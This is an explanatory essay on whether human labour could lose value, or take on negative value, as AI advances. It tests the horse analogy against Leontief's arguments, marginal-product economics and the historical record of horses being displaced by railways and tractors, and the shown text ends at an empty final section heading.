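# Can human labour come to have negative economic value? The horse analogy and its assumptions

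## What it would mean for labour to lose its value

The horse analogy is an argument in economics about the future of human work. Horses ploughed fields and hauled goods through cities until engines took over those tasks, and nearly all working horses left production. If machines come to do most of what people do, the market may have as little use for human labour. Some writers go further and expect that human participation will one day make results worse, which would give labour a negative value. The two claims are often made together, but they rest on different assumptions. A worker can earn very little, or cost more than the work brings in, and still add to output.

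### Leontief's comparison

The best-known version of the horse analogy comes from Wassily Leontief (1906–1999), who won the 1973 Nobel memorial prize in economics for the input-output method, which traces how each industry's products feed into the others. It is unclear when he first drew the comparison. Brynjolfsson and McAfee, in *Will Humans Go the Way of Horses?*, give 1983. Other retellings give 1966, and Acemoglu and Restrepo (2016), in *The race between machines and humans*, trace it to a 1952 article, although the lines they quote from that article do not mention horses. 1983 is too late, because Leontief (1979) already used the example of horses and tractors in *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable?*.

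In that article Leontief used the horses to show that a standard statistic is misleading, because output per worker can climb steeply while workers become unnecessary. Official figures measure the productivity of labour by dividing total output by the number of workers, or by the hours they work. If farms switch to tractors while the harvest stays constant, the same calculation shows the productivity of horses rising every year, since fewer horses are used to produce the same amount of grain, and the productivity of tractors falling. Yet the horses are becoming less cost-effective the whole time. Leontief also gave the example of telephone operators. Several thousand had once handled a million long-distance calls, and with automatic switchboards a few dozen could do it. Calls per operator would keep rising until one operator was left, and become infinite when that operator was dismissed.

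The forecast for people reached a wider public in September 1982 through *The Distribution of Work and Income*, Leontief's article in a Scientific American issue on the mechanisation of work. Conversable Economist's *Automation and Job Loss* (2016) quotes it at length. Leontief argued that earlier machines had replaced muscle, whereas computers were taking over the functions of the nervous system, starting with simple mental tasks and moving on to harder ones. He saw reasons to believe that labour would lose its long-held place as the principal factor of production (economists' term for an input such as labour, land or machinery). If all goods came without work, he argued, nobody would earn a wage, and "everyone would starve in Paradise" until new income policies arrived.

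The next year Leontief explicitly compared workers to horses, in a chapter of the National Research Council's *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983; reprinted on the blog Fabius Maximus, 2015). He wrote that people's role in production was bound to shrink, just as the role of horses on farms was "first diminished and then eliminated" by tractors. He rejected the general proposition that a worker who loses a job in one industry must be able to find one in another, since no such guarantee held for horses. Nor did he think lower wages would save jobs for long. A farmer could put off buying a tractor by cutting the horses' oats ration, but tractors would go on improving without limit, and a horse has to eat. Wages have a floor too, and Leontief thought there was little room to cut them before reaching it.

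*The New Economy*, a *Time* cover story (Alexander, 1983), quotes Leontief's blunt prediction: "Human workers will go the way of the horse." In the same article, a former French finance minister replied that people can adjust, "unless they're asses".

Leontief's forecast was milder than that line suggests. He expected involuntary unemployment to grow as computers spread, although the shift of spending towards services would delay this for a while. He thought machines could not replace creative imagination, but that only a few outstanding people would find a wide market for theirs. He also thought workers could avoid the horses' fate. "Human beings are not horses", he wrote in 1979, since they can reason and vote, and he wanted public policy to give them shorter hours and more income from outside the labour market. Neither the 1979 article nor the 1983 chapter suggests that a worker's presence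 would do damage.

The unemployment Leontief forecast did not come, although wage inequality grew. The American unemployment rate stood above 10% from September 1982 to June 1983, but was 5.5% or below in several later periods, according to Conversable Economist. *Jobs threatened by machines* (Porter, 2016) reported that most economists still rejected the analogy a generation later, though some had begun to waver. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, recalled that at MIT in the 1970s the "smart people" had dismissed technological unemployment and the "stupid people" had worried about it. He conceded that the second group was perhaps less stupid than he had thought. The failed forecast is stronger evidence against Leontief's timing than against his reasoning, which concerned machines able to take over mental work in general, something the word processors and assembly robots of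 1983 could not do.

### What an employer pays for

Whether a firm hires another worker depends on the marginal product of labour rather than on output per worker. The marginal product is the change in total output when one more worker joins and everything else stays the same. Multiplying it by the price of the product gives its value in money. Macmillan's *Competitive Labor Demand*, a textbook passage, gives the example of a firm whose next worker would add 15 units of output that sell at $10 each. That worker is worth $150 to the firm, which will pay up to that amount.

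A second textbook example, in Macmillan's *Value of the Marginal Product and Factor Demand*, shows where hiring stops. On a small wheat farm, the market wage is $200. The fourth worker adds wheat worth $260, the fifth $220, the sixth $180 and the eighth $100, because each extra worker has less left to do. The farm hires five workers, since it would lose $20 by hiring a sixth.

When many employers compete for similar workers, the wage settles at about the value the last worker hired adds. An employer who offers much less loses people to a rival who can profit by offering a little more, and an employer who pays more loses money on the last hire. The wage doesn't depend on average output per worker, which is how Leontief's paradox arises. Suppose two horses remain on a farm that harvests 1,000 bushels. Output per horse is 500 bushels. But if the tractor could do their work in an idle hour, the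 farm would harvest 1,000 bushels without them, so their marginal product is zero.

Upkeep is the cost of keeping a worker, an animal or a machine able to work. For people, it means subsistence. A worker's net value is the marginal product, in money, minus the cost of employing that worker, including upkeep.

In 1821, David Ricardo built a model in which some kinds of machinery cause lasting unemployment, but he assumed a fixed subsistence wage. *A Farewell to Alms* (Clark, 2006) explains that later economists saw that as long as capital and labour can replace each other easily enough, every type of labour keeps a positive marginal product, so full employment is possible at some wage. However, this result sets no lower limit on that wage. Clark uses horses as an example. There was always a wage at which every horse in England could have stayed in work, but it would not have paid for their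 feed, and certainly not for breeding the next generation.

The owner of a horse pays its upkeep and can compare that cost directly with what the horse brings in. A free worker buys food and shelter out of wages, so the employer compares only the wage with what the worker brings in. If wages are the worker's only income, they must still cover upkeep, because nobody can go on accepting less than subsistence. But someone with savings, a pension or public support can take a job that pays too little to live on.

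### Four levels of lost value

A hypothetical worker needs 30 a day to live on, has no other income, and used to add 120 a day to an employer's output. As machines improve, the worker's contribution falls in stages.

| Level | Adds per day | Net of upkeep | What the employer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced value | 100 | 70 | Hires, at a wage of up to 100 |
| Value below upkeep | 20 | −10 | Does not hire at a wage the worker can live on |
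| Zero marginal product | 0 | −30 | Does not hire at any wage above zero |
| Negative marginal product | −5 | −35 | Does not hire even if the worker comes free |

At 100 the worker has suffered a real loss but, unlike the horses, remains in employment. Competition now pushes the wage towards 100 instead of 120. This can happen in a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo, where automation raises total output but may still lower real wages.

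If a worker produces 20 a day but needs 30 to live, an employer would still pay 15 for the work, but the worker could not live on that wage. Porter asks what would follow if the bottom quarter of people in the United States and Europe could find no job at a wage that covers basic staples. Leontief's remark about oats also applies to this case. If upkeep fell from 30 to 18, the worker would be employable again, until better machines reduced the value of the work to 15. If the state instead pays the 30 whether or not the person works, a day's work adds 20 compared with not working.

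None of that helps when a worker's contribution is zero. Leontief's last telephone operator is in this position once the exchange connects every call automatically, because an extra operator would not increase the number of calls connected. Accepting a lower wage cannot win the job back, because the employer would get nothing in return for it. At −5, the worker gets in the way, perhaps by slowing the others down or making mistakes that someone has to correct, and an employer would want to be paid at least 5 to put up with it.

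"Negative value" can refer to either of two columns in the table. Net value is already negative in the second row, where the worker still produces 20 a day, but only in the fourth row does the work itself reduce output. Equitable Growth's *Technological Progress Anxiety*, a post on what it calls "peak horse", explains the animals' decline by noting that at the margin a horse was not worth its feed and care, which is the situation in the second row. That is enough to explain why farmers gave up their horses, so the history of horses cannot by itself show that people will reach the fourth row. In every row, the figures put a price on a day's labour, not on the person who does it.

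An employer who can decline to hire at no cost never incurs the negative net values. The gain from having this worker available, however employer and worker split it, is therefore the net value or zero, whichever is larger. That gain is 70 in the first row and zero in the other three. This reasoning relies on what economists call free disposal, the assumption that anyone with an unwanted input can leave it unused at no cost.

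A little notation shows how much this assumption does. Write *f*(*n*) for output when *n* workers actually take part. Nothing stops *f* from falling, since an eleventh cook in a small kitchen can slow down the other ten. But a firm with *n* workers at its disposal need not use them all. The most it can produce is

*F*(*n*) = the largest value of *f*(*m*) for any *m* from 0 to *n*.

*F* never falls as *n* grows, because every arrangement that is possible with ten workers is still possible with eleven if one stands aside. Standard theory usually assumes a condition of this kind from the start. HET Website's *The Production Function* assumes that more of any input raises output, or at least does not reduce it, up to some maximum point. Similarly, a good's competitive price cannot drop below zero if anyone can throw the good away for free, because no owner would pay to be rid of it. Households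 pay to be rid of their rubbish because dumping it is not free.

### The argument in four premises

The full case, from better machines to human labour with a negative value, has four premises:

1. Machines become general substitutes for people, able to replace them across all kinds of work.
2. What people can earn falls below their upkeep.
3. A person's participation lowers output.
4. Leaving people out has a cost.

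Displacement, meaning the complete removal of a kind of worker from production, requires either the first two premises together or the third. Machines that can do everything may still be expensive, or too few to do everything at once, in which case people keep their jobs at lower pay. Comparative advantage (being able to do a task at a lower opportunity cost than someone else) then helps workers whose earnings still cover their upkeep. If earnings fall below upkeep but machines can't do everything, workers disappear from only some occupations. When railways took over long-distance haulage from English horses, the horses kept ploughing and making short trips until the combustion engine replaced them in that work too.

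Growing demand does not get around the first premise, because extra spending helps workers only if it reaches tasks that machines cannot do more cheaply. A common reassurance is that people displaced in one industry will find work in another, since cheaper goods leave consumers with money to spend. Equitable Growth objects that the same reasoning would have guaranteed horses their oats, apples and grooming. Brynjolfsson and McAfee argue that even infinite demand for transport would have done little for the demand for horses once engines could supply it.

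The third premise leads to displacement more directly. If people's participation lowers output, employers will exclude them even if they offer to work for nothing and need no upkeep. This can happen in a particular job even if machines are not general substitutes for people. But someone who lowers output in one task may be useful in another, so the premise removes people from production altogether only if it holds in every task open to them.

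Leontief argued for versions of the first two premises, with his exception for creative imagination. Labour can have a negative value only if the third and fourth premises both hold. If keeping out the worker who takes away 5 a day costs the employer 3, the employer pays the 3 and loses that amount. If it costs 8, the employer does better to let the worker in and lose 5. The loss is always the smaller of the harm done by taking part and the cost of exclusion, so if either is zero there is no loss.

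## What happened to working horses

### Canals and railways

For about 150 years, improvements in transport increased the demand for horses in England. The great age of canals began there around 1750. A horse on a towpath can pull roughly 50 times as much cargo in a barge as it can in a cart, so some observers predicted that the country would need far fewer horses. But cheaper transport led people to ship far more goods. It is unclear whether the canal routes employed more horses than the old roads had, but across the country, demand for horses held steady or grew.

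Railways competed with horses more directly. In 1831 the owner of a coach service predicted "annihilation", and the prediction was about right for routes with a parallel railway. In early 1830, 29 coaches a day ran between Liverpool and Manchester, and by 1833 only one did. But trains ran only from station to station, so passengers and freight still needed horses at either end, and these short trips increased as rail traffic grew. Between 1851 and 1901 the number of horses working in transport quadrupled. Locomotives were a substitute for horses over long distances, but they made horses more valuable for short trips, which economists call being a complement.

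The railways themselves owned horses well into the motor age. In 1924 the largest British railway, the London, Midland and Scottish, had as many horses as locomotives, 10,000 of each, and just over 1,000 motor vehicles, according to the historian David Edgerton (2008).

Clark puts the number of horses at work in Britain in the early nineteenth century at about one million. The number peaked in 1901, long after the Industrial Revolution, when 3.25 million were working in England. After the combustion engine arrived, it fell to fewer than two million by 1924. Clark attributes the decline to the value of horses' work no longer covering their upkeep.

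These English figures are rough. *Changes through the ages* (Austen, 2024) gives a similar number, more than three million, for the whole United Kingdom in late Victorian times, so Clark's total may cover more than England. It also includes horses that did not work on farms. Vision of Britain's *Generalised Categories for Horses as reported by the Agricultural Census* lists 843,624 horses used for agriculture in England in 1901 and 588,160 in 1931. Farm horses thus fell by about 255,000 in 30 years, while Clark's total fell by more than 1.25 million in 23 years, which suggests that most of the early decline happened in towns and on the roads. War contributed to the decline as well as the engine. Britain lost over 484,000 horses in the First World War, according to the history blog richardjohnbr, a number equal to more than a third of the fall that Clark reports.

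### Why early tractors left horses in work

The American record is much fuller, especially for farms. Steam tractors made little headway on American farms. According to White, a historian of the tractor, they weighed more than 30,000 pounds (about 14 tonnes), sank into wet soil and sometimes exploded. Manufacturers began selling petrol tractors in 1902, but the first ones were almost as heavy. Henry Ford introduced the first successful small model, the Fordson, in 1917. It ploughed well, and in 1922 Ford cut its price from $625 to $395.

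The Fordson was poorly suited to row crops such as corn and cotton. Farmers have to cultivate these crops as they grow, driving between the rows to break up the soil and kill weeds. The Fordson sat too low to pass over the plants, and its wheels were not positioned to run between the rows. Gross (2017), in *Scale versus Scope in the Diffusion of New Technology*, cites a 1922 estimate that tractors of this type could do 77% of the field operations for common grains, but only 38% of those for row crops.

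A tractor could do 38% of the work without replacing 38% of the horses. The same 1922 study estimated that a corn farm needed four to six horses for the jobs a tractor couldn't do, and that five or six horses could run the whole farm. A farmer who bought a tractor could therefore get rid of two horses at most, and perhaps none, which did not justify the expense. White notes that farmers often kept one or two extra horses just for ploughing, the heaviest job of the year. A tractor that could only plough was worth buying if it cost less than those extra horses, but the farmer still kept the rest of the team.

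International Harvester, the largest maker of farm machinery, set out to build an all-purpose tractor. In 1921 its executives voted to stop funding the project, and only a special allocation from the company's president kept it going. The Farmall, as the tractor was called, stood high off the ground and had adjustable wheels, so it could cultivate a growing crop as well as plough. The company built about 200 prototypes in 1924 and began commercial production in 1925, so sources date the Farmall to either year.

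Other changes let tractors take over more of the horse's work. In 1922 International Harvester began offering the power take-off, a shaft that carries power from the tractor's engine to the machine it is towing. Before that, a towed harvester drew its power from a wheel rolling along the ground. Rubber tyres, available from 1932, let tractors haul loads and travel between scattered fields. In 1934 International Harvester began selling a small general-purpose tractor that could replace the single horse or mule on a small farm. The three-point hitch, which the Irish inventor Harry Ferguson developed and Ford adopted in the late 1930s, kept a plough level over uneven ground. By the early 1940s most American farms no longer needed horses, according to *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001), the most detailed economic study of the change.

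If tractors were held back by the limited range of tasks they could do, they should have spread first where the crop suited them. Gross tested this with county records from the Midwest. Between 1925 and 1930, for each additional percentage point of a county's farmland planted with wheat, the share of farms with tractors rose by a further 0.4 percentage points. The amount of corn made no difference. Between 1930 and 1940, once general-purpose tractors were on sale, the pattern reversed, and tractors spread fastest in corn country. The result holds after Gross allows for farm size, local prices, farmers' finances and government relief. In the terms of the previous section, the tractor was not yet a general substitute for the horse in 1920 but was close to being one by 1940.

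### What a horse cost to keep

The number of horses and mules on American farms peaked at 26.7 million in 1918. Olmstead and Rhode estimate that a mature farm horse ate the produce of about three acres of cropland a year. In 1915, the peak year for feed, horses and mules consumed the crop from 93 million acres, of which 79 million fed those on farms and 14 million fed those in cities and mines. Between 1880 and 1920, farm horses and mules alone used about 22% of all harvested cropland. By 1960, the cropland used to feed horses and mules had fallen to five million acres. Farm horses and mules had also grazed about 80 million acres of pasture around 1910, most of which was later used for dairy cows and beef cattle.

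Working horses also took up people's time. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA) estimated that in 1944 tractors saved American farmers 760 million hours of looking after draft animals and 940 million hours of field work, compared with a year around 1920. Together the savings equalled the work of about 850,000 people. The remaining animals still took 792 million hours of care in 1944, or about 63 hours each. By 1960 that had fallen to 109 million hours, while the time farmers spent repairing tractors and related equipment had risen by about 100 million hours.

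The tractor also lowered the price of horses. In real terms, a mature horse in 1925 was worth less than half of what it had been worth in 1915, partly because tractors competed directly with horses. The number of horses cannot fall quickly, so when tractors improve, the price of a horse has to drop until somebody will buy it. If a better tractor makes a team of horses worth $100 less to a farmer, a $100 drop in the team's price makes the horses as good a buy as before.

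Tractors made horses cheaper to keep as well as to buy. Feed was the main expense of keeping a horse, and tractors lowered its price by increasing the supply of farm produce, which brought down crop prices generally. Hay cost about half as much in 1930 as in 1910.

Many economic historians had compared the cost of farming with horses and with tractors, and found surprisingly little difference over several decades. Olmstead and Rhode argue that horses were competitive because their price had collapsed, so the similar costs don't show that the horse remained nearly as good a technology as the tractor. In their view, the comparisons covered a period when farming was still adjusting to the tractor, and horses had become so cheap that it made little sense to raise new ones.

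In 1925 only 1.3% of farms in the southern states of Kentucky, Tennessee, Alabama and Mississippi had a tractor, yet horse prices there had halved since 1920 because the national market was full of animals that northern farms and cities no longer wanted. Cheap horses then helped delay the adoption of tractors in the South. Caterpillar's dealers in California accepted horses in part-exchange and shipped them to southern buyers to keep them off the local market.

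### Why the replacement took decades

Farmers who bought tractors usually kept some of their horses. In 1940, 18.6% of American farms had both tractors and draft animals, 53% had only animals and 4.5% had only tractors. The remaining quarter had neither, and many of them probably hired a neighbour or a contractor for heavy work. By 1954, tractor-only farms had become the largest group, at 37.6%.

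Olmstead and Rhode explain this long overlap partly by the tasks that tractors could not yet do, and partly by treating horses as capital, meaning equipment that costs money to produce and then works for years. Even when a better machine comes on sale, it makes sense for the owner of an old one to keep it running until its work no longer covers its running costs, because the purchase price is already spent. Building another machine of the old kind can stop being worthwhile much sooner.

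To find out when it changed for horses, they compared the price of a mature horse with the cost of raising a colt. They were tempted to call this ratio "Dobbin's q", after the economist James Tobin's q, the ratio of an asset's market price to the cost of producing another one. Breeding is profitable only when the ratio is above one, because below that it is cheaper to buy an existing horse than to raise a new one. The ratio and the breeding rate fell sharply together in the early 1920s, recovered a little in the mid-1930s and then fell again. From 1914 to 1960, a lasting 10% drop in the ratio reduced the number of colts relative to the number of horses by roughly 7% to 9%.

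Breeders left the business quickly. In six important breeding states, the number of registered stallions and jacks (male donkeys used for breeding mules) peaked around 1915 and had typically fallen by more than two-thirds by the mid-1920s. In 1931 the USDA warned that breeders were producing only half of the 1.3 million colts needed each year to maintain the population. With so few young animals, the average age of horses and mules rose from about nine years in 1923 to over twelve and a half in 1935.

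By the mid-1920s, horses made up only 15% to 30% of the pulling power farmers added each year, although they still supplied most of the power in use. Farmers and breeders had mostly decided against the horse within about ten years of the first small tractors, but the animals took another three decades to disappear.

This means Clark's explanation needs some refinement. If a horse's work pays for its feed and care but not for raising a successor, its owner will keep it working until it is old. The population then shrinks because fewer foals are born, even though no owner has a reason to get rid of a healthy horse. Much of the American decline seems to have happened this way. As tractors improved, there must have been more and more horses whose work no longer paid even for their own upkeep, but the breeding figures do not show when this happened.

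The fate of the unwanted horses is consistent with a gradual decline. Clark writes that Britain's horses were "hauled off to the knackers yard". In the United States relatively few went that way at first. *The Use of Horses and Mules on Farms* (Csorba 1959), a USDA report, compares the number slaughtered at federally inspected plants with the fall in the number on farms. In 1940 the farm total fell by 314,000, and the plants killed about 19,000 animals, or 6% of that. The share peaked at 49% in 1956. These percentages omit any slaughter outside the inspected plants, but they overstate the share of all departing animals that went to those plants, because births made the net fall smaller than the number that left. Most of the meat became dog and cat food.

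Many farmers kept their old horses after buying a tractor, and Olmstead and Rhode think affection was part of the reason. This must have slowed the switch to tractors, but they treat it as a minor influence. They attribute the long overlap between horses and tractors mainly to the limits of early tractors and the falling price of horses.

### How fast the horses disappeared

A recent version of the horse analogy depends on how quickly horses declined. *Horses*, a five-minute talk by Andy Jones published in December 2025, describes two centuries of steady improvement in engines, after which 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950. Jones, who works at the AI company Anthropic, concludes that "equivalence to horses was sudden" and compares this with how quickly the company's model Claude took over part of Jones's job.

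The counts do not support the 90% figure. Kilby (2007), in *The Demographics of the U.S. Equine Population*, gives the number of horses and mules every five years from 1900 to 1960. USDA's *Horses and Mules*, a table from the 1959 farm census, has almost identical figures up to 1950. The table below shows Kilby's numbers alongside Olmstead and Rhode's estimates of the share of farm pulling power that came from tractors.

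| Year | Horses and mules (millions) | Compared with 1920 | Tractors' share of farm pulling power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1920 | 25.2 | 100% | 11% |
| 1930 | 18.9 | 75% | 40% |
| 1940 | 13.9 | 55% | 65% |
| 1950 | 7.6 | 30% | 88% |
| 1960 | 3.1 | 12% | 97% |

Between 1930 and 1950 the number fell by 60%. A fall of nearly 90% took about four decades, from 1920 to 1960.

Published totals for American horses vary a good deal, so we should check whether a different count would support Jones's figure. Most of the variation comes from what the counts include. The 25.2 million of 1920 consists of 19.8 million horses and 5.4 million mules on farms, according to USDA's *Horses, Mules, and Motor Vehicles* (1925), which lists another 1.7 million horses off farms. Farmer Mac's *Pasture” Prime?* (2025) puts the peak at about 20 million because it leaves out mules. Olmstead and Rhode's 26.7 million for 1918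 comes from the USDA's yearly estimates, which tend to be higher than the census counts. For 1940, the yearly estimate is 14.5 million and the census count is 13.9 million. Some totals include only animals old enough to work, whose number on farms peaked at 20.7 million in 1923.

Jones's figure of a 90% fall in horses between 1930 and 1950 doesn't fit the counts even if mules are left out. Farms had about 5.4 million mules in 1924. If that was still roughly true in 1930, there were about 13.5 million horses, and a 90% fall would have left about 1.3 million of them in 1950. The other 6.3 million animals in the 1950 count would then have to be mules, which is more than there were in 1924. But mules were becoming rarer. The share of farms that had them fell from 35% in 1920 to 20.5% in 1950. Including horses in towns makes no difference, because hardly any were left by 1930.

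Jones also says that 93% of the 25 million horses of 1920 had gone "not very long after". That would leave 1.75 million, well below the lowest number in Kilby's series. The claim might be true of working animals alone, since many of the horses still on farms in the late 1950s did little or no work.

A fall close to Jones's 90% did happen, but earlier and off the farms. Olmstead and Rhode cite estimates that the number of horses off the farms fell by 89% in 15 years, from 3.45 million in 1910 to 380,000 in 1925. The land used to feed animals in cities and mines also shrank, from 14 million acres in 1915 to two million in 1930. In towns, lorries and cars could do most of the horses' work without a further invention like the Farmall tractor.

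How quickly horses were replaced depended heavily on the work they did. Edgerton notes that Finland's horse population did not peak until the 1950s, because the Finns used horses for logging. Jones's general point is that steady technical progress can bring sudden change for whoever is being overtaken. That fits town horses well, and also the breeders of farm horses, whose market collapsed in a few years, but the farm horses themselves were replaced slowly.

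### The horses that remain

The number of horses in the United States began to rise again after the 1950s, although nobody knows exactly how many there are. Kilby compares three figures for the early 2000s: 3.75 million horses, ponies, mules and donkeys on farms, from a USDA census; 5.1 million horses, from a survey by vets; and 9.2 million horses, from a survey by the American Horse Council, a lobbying group. The census left out people who keep a horse or two on a small plot. The vets surveyed ordinary households, so they probably missed many horses kept for breeding and competition. Kilby considers the highest figure the most complete.

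Hardly any of these animals do the work their ancestors did. Almost all of the 5.3 million that the USDA counted at the start of 1999 were for recreation, according to Olmstead and Rhode. People ride, race and show them, and keep them for company. A few ranches, police forces and carriage operators still use horses for work, as do Amish farmers. Austen writes that Britain now has well under a million horses, which people keep for leisure and sport. In many poorer countries, draft animals still do much of the farm work.

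Because of the revival, total horse numbers are a poor measure of displacement. Kilby's highest figure is about a third of the number of horses and mules in 1920, but the demand for horses as a source of power has almost disappeared. Owners today mostly keep horses for company or sport, and treat the upkeep as the cost of a hobby.

### Whether any horse lowered output

Everything so far is consistent with horses being displaced because of their net value. A negative marginal product would mean that a horse's work reduced the farm's harvest.

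The way farmers responded to prices is evidence against the idea that horses reduced the harvest. When horses and feed became cheap, farmers in the South went on using horses for longer. Low prices would have given them no reason to keep using animals that did more harm than good. Farmers who owned both tractors and horses also kept using the horses for jobs where they were still useful, such as cultivating and hauling.

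By the 1950s many horses were adding very little. Csorba reports that in 1956 about 15% of the horses and mules on American farms did no work or were used only for riding. About two-thirds of the farms that used them for fieldwork did so on fewer than ten days that year, and left them in the pasture the rest of the time. In practice, this is free disposal of the horses' labour. An idle horse still has to eat, but it does not interfere with the tractor's work.

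An extra horse could reduce a farm's output if output is measured by the grain the farm sells. White points out that horses ate more than 20% of the food they helped to grow. A horse that ate three acres' worth of crops and added only two acres' worth to the harvest would leave less grain to sell. Its work would still increase the harvest, and the loss would come entirely from its feed, so this is the familiar case of negative net value, counted in bushels instead of dollars.

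A slow cart holding up motor traffic is a more plausible example of harm, because it delays everyone behind it. Records of farm horses cannot show how common this was.

The clearest American case of horses with a negative value is the wild herds of the West, which do no work. Descended from escaped and released horses, they live on public land, where they compete with cattle for grass and can damage the range. Until the 1960s people could freely capture them, sell them for slaughter or shoot them. A federal law of 1971 put the herds under the protection of the Bureau of Land Management, which has to limit their numbers but could not make unrestricted sales of the animals it removed until 2004. Kilby reports that in 2005 the bureau spent $20.1 million, about half of its budget for wild horses and burros, on keeping animals it had taken off the range. In early 2006 it was holding about 26,000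 of them.

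## How human workers differ from horses

By 1960 tractors supplied 97% of the pulling power on American farms, and hardly any job still needed a horse. The argument that human workers will be replaced in the same way assumes that machines will become general substitutes for people. Economists who reject the horse analogy mostly dispute this assumption. They point out that machines and people are good at different things, that people can learn new work, that people own the machines, and that customers sometimes want a human even when a machine could do the job. All of this is true today, but horses once had weaker versions of some of these protections and lost them.

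### Machines that are better at some tasks than others

The economics blogger Tabarrok (2025), in *What About The Horses?*, argues that engines were very close to perfect substitutes for horses, but that AI is not a perfect substitute for people. A perfect substitute replaces another input at the same fixed rate in every task. To qualify, an AI system that does the work of ten software engineers must also do the work of ten mechanics and ten piano teachers. A system that does the work of a thousand engineers but only two economists is not a perfect substitute, even though it outperforms people at both jobs.

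By that standard, people are not perfect substitutes for one another. Economists measure how easily one input replaces another with the elasticity of substitution, which is the percentage by which firms change the ratio of the two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. It is infinite for perfect substitutes. Tabarrok cites estimates of just under 2 for high-skilled and low-skilled workers. People and computers differ more than these two groups do. Multiplying ten-digit numbers is trivial for a computer and hard for a person, while the reverse is true of moving around a room.

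When machines are uneven in this way, adding more of them raises the amount a person can produce. Each person who does a task that machines do relatively badly frees machines for the tasks they do best. Tabarrok adds that this concerns physical output, not pay. The goods people make could become so abundant that their prices fall by more than productivity rises. On Tabarrok's account, something like this happened to horses: engines made food and transport so cheap that a horse doing the same work as before no longer earned enough to cover its upkeep.

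The farm records do not support Tabarrok's claim that engines were roughly a hundred times better than horses at every task. Early tractors suited grain far better than row crops, and railways took over the long routes while creating more short trips for horses. For about a century, engines were better substitutes for horses in some tasks than in others, and for much of that time the demand for horses grew, much as Tabarrok's theory would predict. Manufacturers then closed those gaps. The unevenness of AI in 2026 is therefore weak evidence of how uneven it will be later, since engineers have most reason to work on the tasks that machines do badly.

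To replace the horse, the engine only had to do each job for less than the horse cost, without being a perfect substitute in the strict sense. A tractor in 1940 probably still had a larger advantage over the horse in ploughing than in cultivating a small cotton plot. The horse could therefore keep a comparative advantage in cultivating even if its work was worth less than its feed.

The supply of engines also mattered. A factory can add tractors much faster than a breeder can add horses, so no lasting shortage of engines kept horses in demand. The supply of AI could expand even more easily, because software can run on every available computer, and robots that build other robots would ease the limit on the supply of machines for physical work.

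Tabarrok says the argument would fail if AI's reasoning stopped improving while robotics advanced greatly. In this worst case, fairly expensive robots with abilities much like a person's would take many jobs without bringing much new technology or income. Workers therefore have more to fear from a machine that resembles them than from one that is brilliant at some things and hopeless at others. Tabarrok thinks this worst case is possible but unlikely.

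### New tasks and new tools

Unlike a horse, a farm worker can drive a tractor. Using such machines, each farmer produces far more than before and can still make a living even though the price of food has plummeted. New machines also create new kinds of work. In a September 2026 post on the blog Noahpinion, the economist Noah Smith gives the example of software engineers, who now write less code themselves and spend more of their time deciding what code AI should write, checking the result and fitting it into products.

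Horses had a little of this versatility. When railways replaced coaches, owners put horses to work hauling goods to and from the stations. But horses could do only a few kinds of work, and engines could eventually do them all. People keep adding to the kinds of work they can do, with no obvious limit.

The standard reply is that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could do the new tasks too. AGI here means AI that, together with robots, can do every task a human worker can do. Versatility protects people from narrow machines. Power looms, for example, created work for mechanics because a loom can't repair a loom, but AGI could do the repairs too. Tabarrok imagines people moving up a level each time AI takes over the one below, until everyone runs a research laboratory or a company staffed by machines. But running a laboratory is also a task, and if AI could do everything the director does,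 people would have no level to move up to.

Smith still expects that people will always have the important task of keeping AI systems on track. To replace workers wholesale, AI would have to act much more independently, which Smith thinks would make it less reliable from a human point of view. This forecast about the limits of the technology could be right, but it amounts to denying that AGI will arrive in the sense defined above.

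A related defence is that jobs are bundles of tasks. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn't AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) takes this idea from *Messy Jobs*, a book by the economists Luis Garicano, Jin Li and Yanhui Wu, and illustrates it with radiology. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. The American College of Radiology now lists more than 500 AI imaging products cleared by the US regulator, yet radiologists are in short supply. Reading scans is only part of their job. They also compare their findings with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is, tell others what they found and sign the report.

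Some bundles of tasks are especially hard to split because one failed step ruins the whole. The economist Albrecht (2026) argues in *You are not a horse* that the relevant price in surgery, aviation or structural engineering is the cost per successful result, so a cheap machine that sometimes fails can be more expensive than a person or a machine supervised by a person.

Horses on corn farms in the 1920s also did a bundle of tasks, and farmers kept them until general-purpose tractors could do the tasks that earlier tractors could not. Bundling delayed the horses' replacement, but it also meant that one further improvement in the tractor could make the whole team unnecessary.

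Employers can also take bundles of tasks apart and concentrate the tasks that need a person in a few jobs. Furman (2026), in *AI Could Do My First Job. Not My Last*, considers the White House Council of Economic Advisers, which Furman chaired from 2013 to 2017 and which had a staff of about 35. Furman now believes that about ten people with AI could do most of what it did then. The chair's work was largely meetings, speeches, briefing the president and testifying to Congress, which AI can't take over. In an earlier job as a junior member of staff, Furman mostly wrote analyses on a computer and emailed them to someone, and Furman estimates that AI could do 95% of that job.

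### Owning the machines

Unlike horses, people own property, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee think this difference is critical. People own all the private wealth in capitalist societies, directly or through pension funds and the like, so if machines generate the income that workers used to earn, it still goes to people, who can choose to share it. Their model is Alaska, where a fund set up in 1976 invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays a yearly dividend to each eligible resident ($1,884 in 2014). Voters approved the constitutional amendment behind the fund by two to one, and Brynjolfsson and McAfee expect people elsewhere to vote for similar measures, or for limits on technologies that destroy jobs. They add that people can revolt if voting fails.

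Income from ownership does not make a person's work more valuable. Someone who lives on an Alaskan dividend or on shares in a robot company may be comfortable even if no employer would pay anything for their labour. Ownership could support people if machines became general substitutes for human labour, but whether machines will do so is a separate question. Ownership is also very uneven. Brynjolfsson and McAfee cite estimates that the poorer half of the population has generally owned about 5% of all wealth or less, and that the richest 1% held 48% of the world's wealth in 2014.

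Ownership can affect the demand for human work in two ways. Owners who vote can reserve tasks for people by law, as many countries do in medicine. Such a rule creates paid work even where a machine would do it better, for as long as the rule is in force. The owners of the machines also decide how to spend the income from them. After farms mechanised, little of the extra money went on anything a horse could supply. Tabarrok thinks people will fare better than horses did, because the owners are human and will spend much of their gains on things that humans make.

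### Customers who want a person

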